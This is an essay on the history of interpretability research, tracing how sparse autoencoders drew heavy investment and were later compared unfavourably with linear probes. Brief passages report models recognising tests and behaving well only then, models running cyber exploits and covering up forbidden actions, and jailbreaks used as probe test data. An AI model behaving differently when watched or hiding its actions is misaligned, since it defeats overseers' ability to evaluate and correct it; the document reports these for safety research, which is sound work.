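# How interpretability research agendas gain and lose momentum before validation

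## Interpretability methods and what it means to validate one

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside, and nobody writes down what they mean. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the network's internal computations, as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. By the start of 2025, its most popular tool for decomposing networks was the sparse autoencoder, which was meant to break a network's internal states into concepts people could understand.

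In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote that they "speculate that the field is over-invested" in sparse autoencoders. In an earlier update, the team had named scaling the method to larger models as one of its two main goals. They changed their minds partly because linear probes, which are older and far simpler, were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. Interpretability researchers already knew about linear probes, so the main question is how they came to put so much work into sparse autoencoders before anyone had carefully compared them with the obvious alternative.

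### What the methods do

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, called the layer's activation for that input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, a typical layer's activation has 2,304 numbers for each word or word fragment in the text.

When an image classifier labels a picture "dog", a saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly drove the label. Some methods calculate how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount; others blank out patches of the picture and record how far the score falls. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place such methods in earlier work in the field that tried to explain individual model decisions. They also note that the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of a large one, and that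 a picture with a blanked-out patch resembles nothing in the training data, so the network may respond oddly.

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a network's activations to detect a labeled concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful. To build one, researchers label a few thousand prompts as harmful or harmless and record the activation x that each produces. They then fit weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive for the harmful prompts and negative for the rest. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it can only find concepts that someone has labeled. It also detects only correlation, so it may pick up information about harmfulness that the network never uses in producing its answer.

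A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train, without labels, to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active items in a large learned dictionary. Each item is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent matches one concept, so that a person could read "legal text" or "French" from the few that are active. The appeal over a probe is that a sparse autoencoder might reveal concepts nobody had thought of.

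### Superposition

The simplest dictionary would be the network's own neurons, one per position in the activation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. Researchers usually call these concepts "features". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form and demonstrated superposition in very small networks.

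A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more than n features if it can tolerate some interference, meaning that activating one feature looks like slightly activating others.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. If one of the five is active at strength 1, projecting onto each feature's direction gives readings of 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero leaves only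 the active feature, at 0.69. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a nonlinear readout removes small interference but also shrinks the real values. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the same procedure removes both and leaves a reading of 0.31 for the inactive feature between them, so superposition works only if features seldom occur together.

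If real networks do this, several familiar tools are inadequate. Principal component analysis, the usual way to find the main directions in a dataset, cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions. Probes can find more, but only for one labelled concept at a time. A method that learns a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions seemed like a solution, and Sharkey and colleagues say this is why the field looked for one.

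The argument for sparse dictionaries has weaknesses. Elhage and colleagues named two other routes: train networks that have no superposition, or change networks so that their superposition is easier to decode. They expected the first to reduce performance considerably. They also wrote of their own toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or only useful. Also, not every feature is a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites work in which meaningful features have a more complicated shape, but says sparse dictionaries can still help there.

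### The autoencoder's equations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. For an activation x, an encoder computes how active each latent is:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here f is a function that sets many entries to zero, for instance by replacing every negative number with 0. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x ≈ W_dec z + b

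Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over many activations,

loss = ‖x − (W_dec z + b)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, λ times the sum of the entries of z, penalises using many latents or using them strongly. Some newer designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents, 32 times the length of the activation, with 80 to 320 active at once.

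An invented example fits on a napkin. Let activations have two numbers and the dictionary three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b = (0.1, 0) and λ = 0.1, and take the activation x = (1.3, 1.6). Subtracting b leaves (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly twice the third direction, so z = (0, 0, 2) rebuilds x perfectly at a loss of 0.2. But z = (1.2, 1.6, 0) rebuilds it perfectly too, at a loss of 0.28. Training favours the first answer. (Strictly, the penalty also shaves the 2 down to 1.95, where the loss is 0.1975.)

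Suppose the first latent stands for "French" and the second for "legal text", and that the network represents a French contract as those two concepts together. The autoencoder still gets a lower loss by using a third latent for the combination. The loss doesn't measure which concepts the network uses. Sharkey and colleagues discuss several problems of this kind in real dictionaries, and conclude that under enough optimisation pressure sparsity stops being a good proxy for interpretability.

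### Why safety researchers wanted a dictionary

Much of the demand came from people worried about AI safety. Behavioural tests show how a model behaves only on the inputs that testers thought of, and a model that detects a test may behave well only while it lasts. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to list every feature in a model. A complete list would be a large step towards showing that the model contains no machinery for, say, deliberate deception, and it might expose dangers that nobody had thought to look for. This is a very high bar, because a list with gaps cannot show that something is absent. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a sceptical commentary, recounts that in April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The practical need has since grown. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability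 team priorities update*, reports that a recent Anthropic model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human overseer to read.

### Why validation is hard

Validation is evidence that a method does what its proponents claim. A thermometer is easy to validate because water boils at a known temperature. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so there is nothing to check a dictionary of concepts against. Smith and colleagues doubt that a single true set of concepts exists.

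Inspecting the latents is a natural but weak substitute. A researcher collects the texts that activate a latent most strongly and looks for what they have in common. People readily find patterns, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that the same procedure often yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. They cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

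So researchers fell back on proxy metrics, scores that are easy to compute and stand in for usefulness. The most common ones measure reconstruction. Explained variance, for example, is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. It runs from 0 for a reconstruction no better than that guess to 1 for a perfect one. Such scores are useful for ranking autoencoders, and reconstruction error does affect a model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues mention a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the true activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. But the DeepMind team, in its December 2025 retrospective *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, asked what a lower but still nonzero error means and how much error is acceptable.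 The score also doesn't measure whether the concepts are right, and as the French contract example illustrates, a perfect reconstruction can come from the wrong ones.

There are three ways to do better without the missing list.

A null test runs a method where there is nothing to find and checks whether it produces a finding anyway. For a saliency map, this can mean scrambling the network's weights and checking that the map changes. For sparse autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, trained only the remaining parts, and scored the result with the usual metrics. This partly trained version scored nearly as well as the fully trained one, which suggests that a good score is not evidence that training discovered the network's concepts. The result mainly counts against the metrics, because the fully trained autoencoder might still have found real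 concepts and the metrics would not show it.

A second way to validate a method is to choose a downstream task, a practical task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and compare the method with a baseline, a simpler or older method given the same task. (The DeepMind retrospective calls this a "proxy task", which is nearly the opposite of a proxy metric.) Smith and colleagues chose the detection of harmful requests. They took requests from existing datasets, added jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) to some of them, and tested on different jailbreaks from those used in training. They expected a classifier built on a few latents to do well on the unfamiliar jailbreaks because it would have less room to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

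The baseline has to be good. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) call for "strong baselines". The companion post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that this emphasis came from seeing promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappear once the researchers looked hard for a better baseline.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to reading too much into such comparisons. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give classifiers that generalise better than an ordinary probe. His objection seems right, since losing to a probe does not prove that an autoencoder's dictionary is wrong. But it does count against the claim that the dictionary is useful, at least for that task. The DeepMind researchers replied in roughly those terms, saying that a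 method justified on practical grounds ought to help with tasks people care about.

The third way is to test a method where researchers have built in the correct answer. Some compile a known program into a network's weights and check whether the method can recover it. Korznikov and colleagues instead drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, mixed about 20 of them at a time into artificial activations, trained autoencoders on the mixtures, and measured how close the nearest latent came to each true direction. The superposition hypothesis holds by construction in this synthetic data, which makes the test easier, so success would be little evidence that the method works on real language models, but failure is harder to excuse. Three of the four autoencoder designs missed more than 90% of the directions, even though they reconstructed the activations tolerably well.

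### Momentum and delay to test

None of these tests needs special equipment. Two quantities help describe their timing. Momentum is the flow of papers, people and money into a method. Robert Wiblin gave a rough sense of it for mechanistic interpretability as a whole when he introduced a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, saying the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Delay to test is the time from the first influential claim for a method to the first adequate test of it. An adequate test is a null test, a comparison with a fair baseline or a check against a known answer, and its result could have gone against the claim.

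Deciding when the delay before validation starts and ends takes judgement. For sparse autoencoders, it could be measured from the 2022 work on toy models, which made the case for a dictionary, or from the first dictionaries for language models in 2023, and this choice changes the length of the delay by a year. Some delay is also unavoidable, because a new method needs a period of funded development before a comparison is fair.

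Momentum and the delay before validation matter most in combination. Three people pursuing an untested method for a decade waste little effort, but hundreds can use a great deal of it in eighteen months. The harm from a late test is therefore roughly proportional to the momentum that builds up during the delay. Both measures also apply outside AI. For example, psychiatric geneticists who linked single genes to depression and brain imagers who relied on faulty statistical thresholds made influential claims that were not adequately tested until later.

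## How laboratories took up sparse autoencoders and later cut back

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did most of the large-scale work on sparse autoencoders. Their researchers wrote papers, posted informal progress notes and argued in public comment threads. These provide a good record of what the researchers believed at the time, which can be compared with what they later remembered.

### From artificial data to a commercial model

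The method started in December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from features they chose, so they knew which features the method should find. They then trained a one-layer autoencoder on these activations, with a penalty on active latents. It recovered the features, although some people had expected such a simple method to fail.

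Researchers first tested sparse autoencoders on data into which they had built superposition, so they could check the results against a known answer. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a follow-up by other researchers, says that the technique struggled on real models but later showed some promise on extremely small ones. It was reasonable to treat this as an engineering problem, since the autoencoders were small and nobody yet knew how to train them well.

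Two papers extended the method to real language models in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, first released that September, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) concluded that a scalable method needing no labels could resolve superposition. In October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, for which its researchers trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A "monosemantic" unit responds to only one thing, while a "polysemantic" unit responds to several unrelated things.

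Most of the evidence in both papers was about how easily the latents could be described. People, or language models standing in for them, tried to describe what activated each latent, and they succeeded much more often than with neurons. The papers also used this measure to compare the latents with other ways of decomposing activations without labels. Neither paper compared the latents with a linear probe on a practical task.

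In May 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers forced this latent to a high value, the model answered as if it were the bridge. Other latents seemed to track deception or security flaws in code, as safety researchers had hoped.

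The bridge demonstration showed that a latent could change a model's behaviour, but not that latents were a better way to do this than steering vectors, which take almost no compute to make. A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on prompts with a concept and on prompts without it, and researchers add it to the model's activations. Anthropic's paper did not systematically compare the two methods on a task chosen in advance. In December 2025, the DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that work in this period had cleared "basic hurdles", such as showing that nothing broke at the scale of a frontier model.

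### A year of better scores

Google DeepMind's own work in early 2024 was careful. In an April update, its team reported trying to replicate several training tricks from Anthropic's January and February updates. A method for reviving latents that never activate did worse than the older method until the team modified it. The team also announced a new design that reconstructed activations more accurately for the same number of active latents. The field's checks at this point concerned how to train autoencoders and did not address whether anyone should use them.

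In June Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an autoencoder design that directly fixes the number of active latents, and described a 16-million-latent autoencoder they had trained on GPT-4. They claimed that autoencoders improve predictably with size. Besides measuring reconstruction, they checked whether single latents matched concepts they had chosen beforehand, which is closer to a practical test. But they used this check to rank autoencoders against one another and did not test whether any of them beat an ordinary probe.

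DeepMind followed in July with another design, JumpReLU, in which a latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. The team again justified the design by its lower error at a given sparsity. They then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope surely added to the method's momentum, because a student could now study a dictionary without paying to train one. It also made the method much easier to test, and the team used the autoencoders in the study that later changed their minds.

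By this time some researchers were worried about the scores. In mid-2024 Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that even the best autoencoders reconstructed activations badly, and that the usual way of reporting the damage hid this. Many papers reported "loss recovered". Let L be the model's normal error at predicting text, L_SAE its error when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the true activation, and L_0 its error when zeros replace it. Then

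loss recovered = (L_0 − L_SAE) / (L_0 − L)

Replacing the activations with zeros wrecks the model, so L_0 is very large and almost any reconstruction gets a high score. Suppose that L is 2.0, L_SAE is 2.15 and L_0 is 12. The autoencoder recovers 9.85 out of 10, or 98.5%, but the small remaining error takes a lot of compute to remove. Under the scaling law DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models in 2022, error falls towards about 1.69 as compute grows, and reducing it from 2.15 to 2.0 takes more than ten times the compute. In this sense, an autoencoder that scores 98.5% would lose the benefit of over 90% of the compute used to train the model.

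Bushnaq estimated that real autoencoders did at least this much damage when inserted at a single layer. Tracing a computation through a network means inserting them at several layers.

Gao largely agreed, and wrote that measuring loss recovered against zeros "gives misleadingly big numbers". His proposed remedy was a better proxy metric, a second score for how well people could explain when each latent activates. Nanda replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality" but guessed that the tool could be useful anyway. Two of the people best placed to act on the warning had accepted most of it about nine months before DeepMind cut back.

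By the end of 2024, researchers had become more questioning about the method. In a December talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) set out to assess the evidence for it and its biggest problems. A month later Sharkey and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and DeepMind, wrote in a section heading of their survey that decomposition methods "lack solid theoretical foundations". Sharkey had also co-written the interim report of December 2022.

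### The cutbacks

DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was deprioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders. The immediate cause was the probing study, in which linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly and classifiers built on autoencoder latents did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the result disheartening, but said they would not have changed course because of it alone. Other groups had also reported poor results on steering and on unlearning (making a model forget something). Taking these results together, Smith and colleagues argued that any one task might suit autoencoders badly, but if the method were a big step forward, researchers should not have had such trouble finding tasks where it outperformed other methods.

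The decision was more limited than is commonly believed. The team kept sparse autoencoders as a tool and thought them promising for exploring a model's failures when nobody knows what to look for. They also wanted more research on the method's limitations, and much less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They said they were unsure what their own result meant, because on reflection they were no longer confident that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a probe on unfamiliar data.

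In December 2025 the team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Nanda, Josh Engels and others, proposed starting from a safety problem, picking a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. Its leading example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it could detect that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat the steering vector. The DeepMind team wrote that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

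This is good evidence about one method on one problem, but weaker evidence for a whole research strategy, because a team that looks for cases where simple methods worked will find some.

Anthropic changed course later and gave different reasons. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had moved substantially towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Most of the stated reasons concerned new needs for the team's work. Models had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to find out why. Models' written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide to what they were doing, a trend OpenAI had reported for its own GPT-6 Astra.

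Lindsey concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text are proving more tractable. They include the natural language autoencoders described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). But Anthropic has continued to work on sparse autoencoders. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included a new variant, averaged over whole turns of a conversation, and called the method "a valuable tool".

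The evidence from the two laboratories therefore differs. DeepMind's researchers cut back after sparse autoencoders did worse in a comparison they ran. At Anthropic, urgent problems and newer tools seem to have drawn effort away from full decomposition, and a team can move on in this way without deciding whether the old method worked.

### Why the comparisons came late

DeepMind's researchers have been unusually frank about the delay, but only some of the reasons they give appear in documents written before the negative results. Those reasons deserve more weight.

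One explanation is the lack of ground truth, which the Google DeepMind team complained about in its April 2024 update. The team had tried to get around the problem with Tracr, a program that compiles known algorithms into a network's weights. Compiled networks have spare capacity, so the researchers tried to compress them to force superposition, but concluded that this might be very difficult to do without changing the algorithm itself. They also tried the small networks from Anthropic's work on superposition, but found them too simple to learn much from about language models. A few months later, Nanda made the related comment that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of an autoencoder.

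The lack of a list of true concepts explains only part of the delay, because comparing sparse autoencoders with probes requires labelled prompts, not such a list. Of the datasets that DeepMind eventually used, AdvBench had been public since July 2023 and HarmBench since February 2024. A fair trial on harmful requests required decent dictionaries for a chat model, and outsiders had few of those before Gemma Scope. But researchers could have run rough comparisons on smaller models and easier concepts as soon as the first dictionaries existed. About seventeen months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and DeepMind's announcement. Somewhere between six months and a year of that looks avoidable to me, though the dates don't support a more precise estimate.

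The other reasons come from hindsight. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda described the first half of 2024 as a period of improving "pretty mediocre metrics" without learning much. Researchers could always reduce reconstruction error further, and each reduction felt like progress and made a publishable result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is more critical, stating that the team made "significant tactical errors" and would have moved much faster by measuring progress on practical tasks.

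High hopes also played a part. Smith and colleagues wrote that the community's large investment made most sense if sparse autoencoders might transform everything else in interpretability. That possibility is a decent reason to fund a long shot but a poor reason to test it late, because an inexpensive early test is worth more when more people and money are committed.

Researchers' taste also played a part. The DeepMind researchers noticed in themselves and their colleagues a strong bias towards "fancy" techniques that are satisfying to think about, over simpler ones such as linear probes. They compared their position in early 2025 to having a hammer and looking for a nail. Someone in that position wants the method to succeed and tends to search for a task where it does. The academic team whose promising results disappeared against better baselines had faced the same temptation.

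The dated documents are solid evidence of what the teams measured and which problems they knew about. The later explanations are weaker evidence, because people who know the outcome tend to remember the signs that pointed to it. The accounts also come from a small group of people. Nanda is an author of the March 2025 post, the December 2025 post and the talk, and a co-author of the January 2025 survey, so their agreement is closer to the word of one source than of four. The December post also argues for a new strategy, and an unflattering account of the old one helps that case, though the post denies that the team changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. The biggest limitation is that these documents can't show what would have happened if the comparisons had been available in early 2024. The teams might have stopped, or they might have blamed immature autoencoders and carried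 on, with some justification.

### Warnings that changed little

Critics were asking for better tests before the method existed. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* that the field relied too much on intuition and appealing visualisations, and that researchers should state hypotheses an experiment could refute. Their main examples were saliency maps and studies of single neurons. In 2022, Tilman Räuker and colleagues surveyed more than 300 papers and called for benchmarks to measure whether interpretability tools help with practical work.

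Stephen Casper, one of Räuker's co-authors, argued this further in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts from early 2023. He wanted to judge tools by whether an engineer could use them to find and fix problems, and complained that researchers relied on toy problems and hand-picked examples. That August, two months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the main accounts of how interpretability would reduce AI risk and found nearly all of them weak. Segerie also thought the field was absorbing too much of the safety community's talent.

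These critics were largely right about evaluation, and the DeepMind team has said so. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks Casper and others for making its points earlier. It also thanks Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at DeepMind, for being right about many of them "well before we were", so the team had access to the argument before accepting it.

Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, blamed the community's culture for this limited effect. Commenting on the December 2025 post, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and accused the community of "genius worship", citing Anthropic's Chris Olah as the example. Deference may well have mattered, but a comment from a long-standing opponent can't establish how much.

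Timing offers a less personal explanation. All four critiques appeared before the autumn of 2023, so they addressed earlier methods or the field in general. An enthusiast could agree with all of them and still believe that sparse autoencoders were the answer, since their units were legible in a way that neurons were not. The critics also had no result showing that the method lost to something simpler. Bushnaq's warning did include numbers about autoencoders, and Gao and Nanda promptly agreed with it, but it concerned reconstruction and left open whether an imperfect dictionary might still be useful. The March 2025 result was harder to set aside because it showed sparse autoencoders losing to a simpler method on a task that people cared about, and it came from a team that had hoped for the opposite.

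### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think that DeepMind drew too broad a lesson. In late 2025, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao's main argument is that this understanding helps with debugging. When two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same outputs on every test run so far, knowing the mechanism can tell them apart even if more testing can't. This matters most when a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

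Gao also denies that the ambitious programme has stalled. He points to his group's work on "circuit sparsity", which means training networks in which most connections are zero. A computation in such a network runs through few parts, so researchers can trace it and then check their account by disabling everything outside the traced circuit. If the model stops doing the task, the account was incomplete. This check is more demanding than a reconstruction score. However, these networks are specially trained, and explaining one does not yet explain a commercial model.

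One reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questioned the goal. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about the system, it seems unattainable, because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail that no human could hold it all. A weaker goal, that a person could answer any specific question given plenty of time, is more plausible but gives up much of what made the original ambition attractive.

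The DeepMind researchers see more value in undirected research than the word "pivot" suggests. They accept that it may produce the most important insights and want part of the field to continue with it, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They argue that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. A commenter on their post objected that nobody could have written a plan for the impact of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, least of all one that had to pay off within ten years. That is true, but Newton's theory made predictions about the planets that could have failed. Researchers can study mechanisms out of curiosity and still test their ideas early, and the trouble with sparse autoencoders in 2024 was that there were too few tests.

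*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the camps. It agrees that work needs grounding in real behaviour and data, but argues that both sides are missing something. It proposes a system called Predictive Concept Decoders as an alternative.

### A challenge to the founding example

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a more radical criticism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. If that is right, sparse autoencoders were designed to solve a problem that large networks mostly don't have. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, labels the essay a working hypothesis.

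Cammarata's view deserves particular attention because he helped produce the evidence. In 2019, he and Olah were studying InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination across those neurons for later layers to read. In 2020, they used this example to introduce superposition in *Zoom In*. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

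His alternative, which he calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. Its final set of triggers therefore looks arbitrary to anyone who didn't see the intermediate steps. In one case, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Estimates of the share of neurons that are interpretable have risen sharply. *Towards Monosemanticity* reported a median neuron score of 0 on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata has since done preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as "neuron poles". He now estimates that about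 90% of these poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. When he and his colleagues first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost none of its neurons easy to interpret. He has since retrained the model with architectural improvements that other researchers had devised for better learning, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

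There are good reasons not to accept the 90% figure yet. Cammarata says it depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a lenient judge will count all of these as one thing. "Related offshoots" is also a loose criterion, because almost any two topics can be connected with enough effort. Watching neurons develop during training is a better test, because the intermediate steps might not be there. Cammarata reports finding them wherever he has looked.

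Inspection also has a known weakness. Sharkey and colleagues pointed out, in discussing latents, that people often find plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. A natural way to check for this would be to run Cammarata's tools on random combinations of neurons. If 90% of those also seemed legible, the original 90% figure would mean little.

A complete retraction of the car circuit would remove a famous piece of evidence that superposition happens in a real network. It would not refute superposition, which Elhage and colleagues produced in very small networks where they could see the whole arrangement. Losing that evidence still matters for the history of the field, because the example had stood for about six years before one of its discoverers publicly withdrew the interpretation.

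testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied to this essay and a companion post from Goodfire. The companion post reports, among other things, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The reply praises the work but asks which texts the researchers used. Ordinary documents are the easy case, and safety researchers need explanations that hold in strange ones: jailbreaks, gibberish, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a baseline that costs nothing, which is to check whether an explanation of a neuron predicts the model's behaviour any better than simply reading the prompt.

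## What counts of papers, researchers and money show about concentration

Counts of papers and staff cover many more people than the laboratories' own accounts do. They show that mechanistic interpretability grew much faster than AI research as a whole, and that a large share of the work was on sparse autoencoders. They are weaker evidence about why people joined.

### Growth in papers

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They used a program to extract keywords from titles and authors' keyword lists, then merged variants of the same term. They found "mechanistic interpretability" in 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

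The conferences grew too, from 12,121 papers in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025. If mechanistic interpretability had kept its 2023 share, it would have had about 21 papers in 2025, so the conferences' growth accounts for less than a tenth of its increase.

For sparse autoencoders alone, the most recent figures come from Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language.)

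| Year | Mechanistic interpretability papers at five conferences | All papers at those conferences | Per 1,000 papers | Sparse autoencoder studies in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 5.1 | 53 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 66 (to 12 October) |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a growth curve. They selected the studies for a critical review, searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, and dated each study by its published version, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts as a 2025 study.

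Keyword counts can also mislead because authors can change their keywords without changing their work. Some of the 100 papers from 2025 might have had the keyword "analysis" or "probing" a few years earlier. Relabelling probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because the broader keyword "interpretability" also became more common. In its peak year between 2023 and 2025, it appeared on 4.4 times as many papers as in 2022, while the conferences grew by a factor of about 2.3.

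Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, ran into similar trouble with publication databases. In Web of Science, the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. That search missed relevant papers without the phrase and all work posted only on blogs and forums. In PubMed, the medical database, the phrase mostly returned papers about mechanisms in medicine. The absolute numbers are therefore unreliable, though both counts rise steeply.

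Mechanistic interpretability is also a small part of the wider literature on interpretable machine learning. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), the Scopus database lists 8,097 publications from 2025 that mention both "machine learning" and "interpretable". A boom in mechanistic interpretability can transform the work of a few hundred people and hardly show in that literature.

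Other areas of AI have had similar booms. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability grew by a factor of 3.7 between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the number grew by a factor of 4.4 for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering, and 3.8 for state space models, an alternative to the standard design of language models.

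### Which methods took the effort

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, sorted a decade of papers on interpreting language-processing systems by type of method. They retrieved 14,676 papers and had a language model pick out the 2,009 relevant ones and classify them. One author checked 100 by hand and agreed with over 90% of the labels.

Within NLP, the largest family of methods was feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its effect on the output and includes saliency maps. Its share fell from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while the share on explanations that a model writes in ordinary language rose from about 10% to 25%. Probing and mechanistic interpretability had about 12% each over the whole period. One family therefore accounted for nearly half the field years before sparse autoencoders arrived, so this kind of concentration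 also occurs outside the AI safety community.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on "sparse coding", its term for sparse autoencoders and related methods. It estimates that 100 to 200 worked on reverse engineering networks and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability, the approach DeepMind now favours. The estimate for detecting lies and deception, arguably the application that safety researchers want most, is 10 to 50.

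Ten of the review's interpretability lines add up to 300 to 680 people, about a sixth of whom worked on sparse coding. The review lists 157 papers and posts under the same ten lines, and 44 of them (28%) are on sparse coding. Sparse coding would have a larger share of papers than of people if papers on sparse autoencoders were unusually easy to produce, but the comparison is rough. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the same people and papers appear under several lines.

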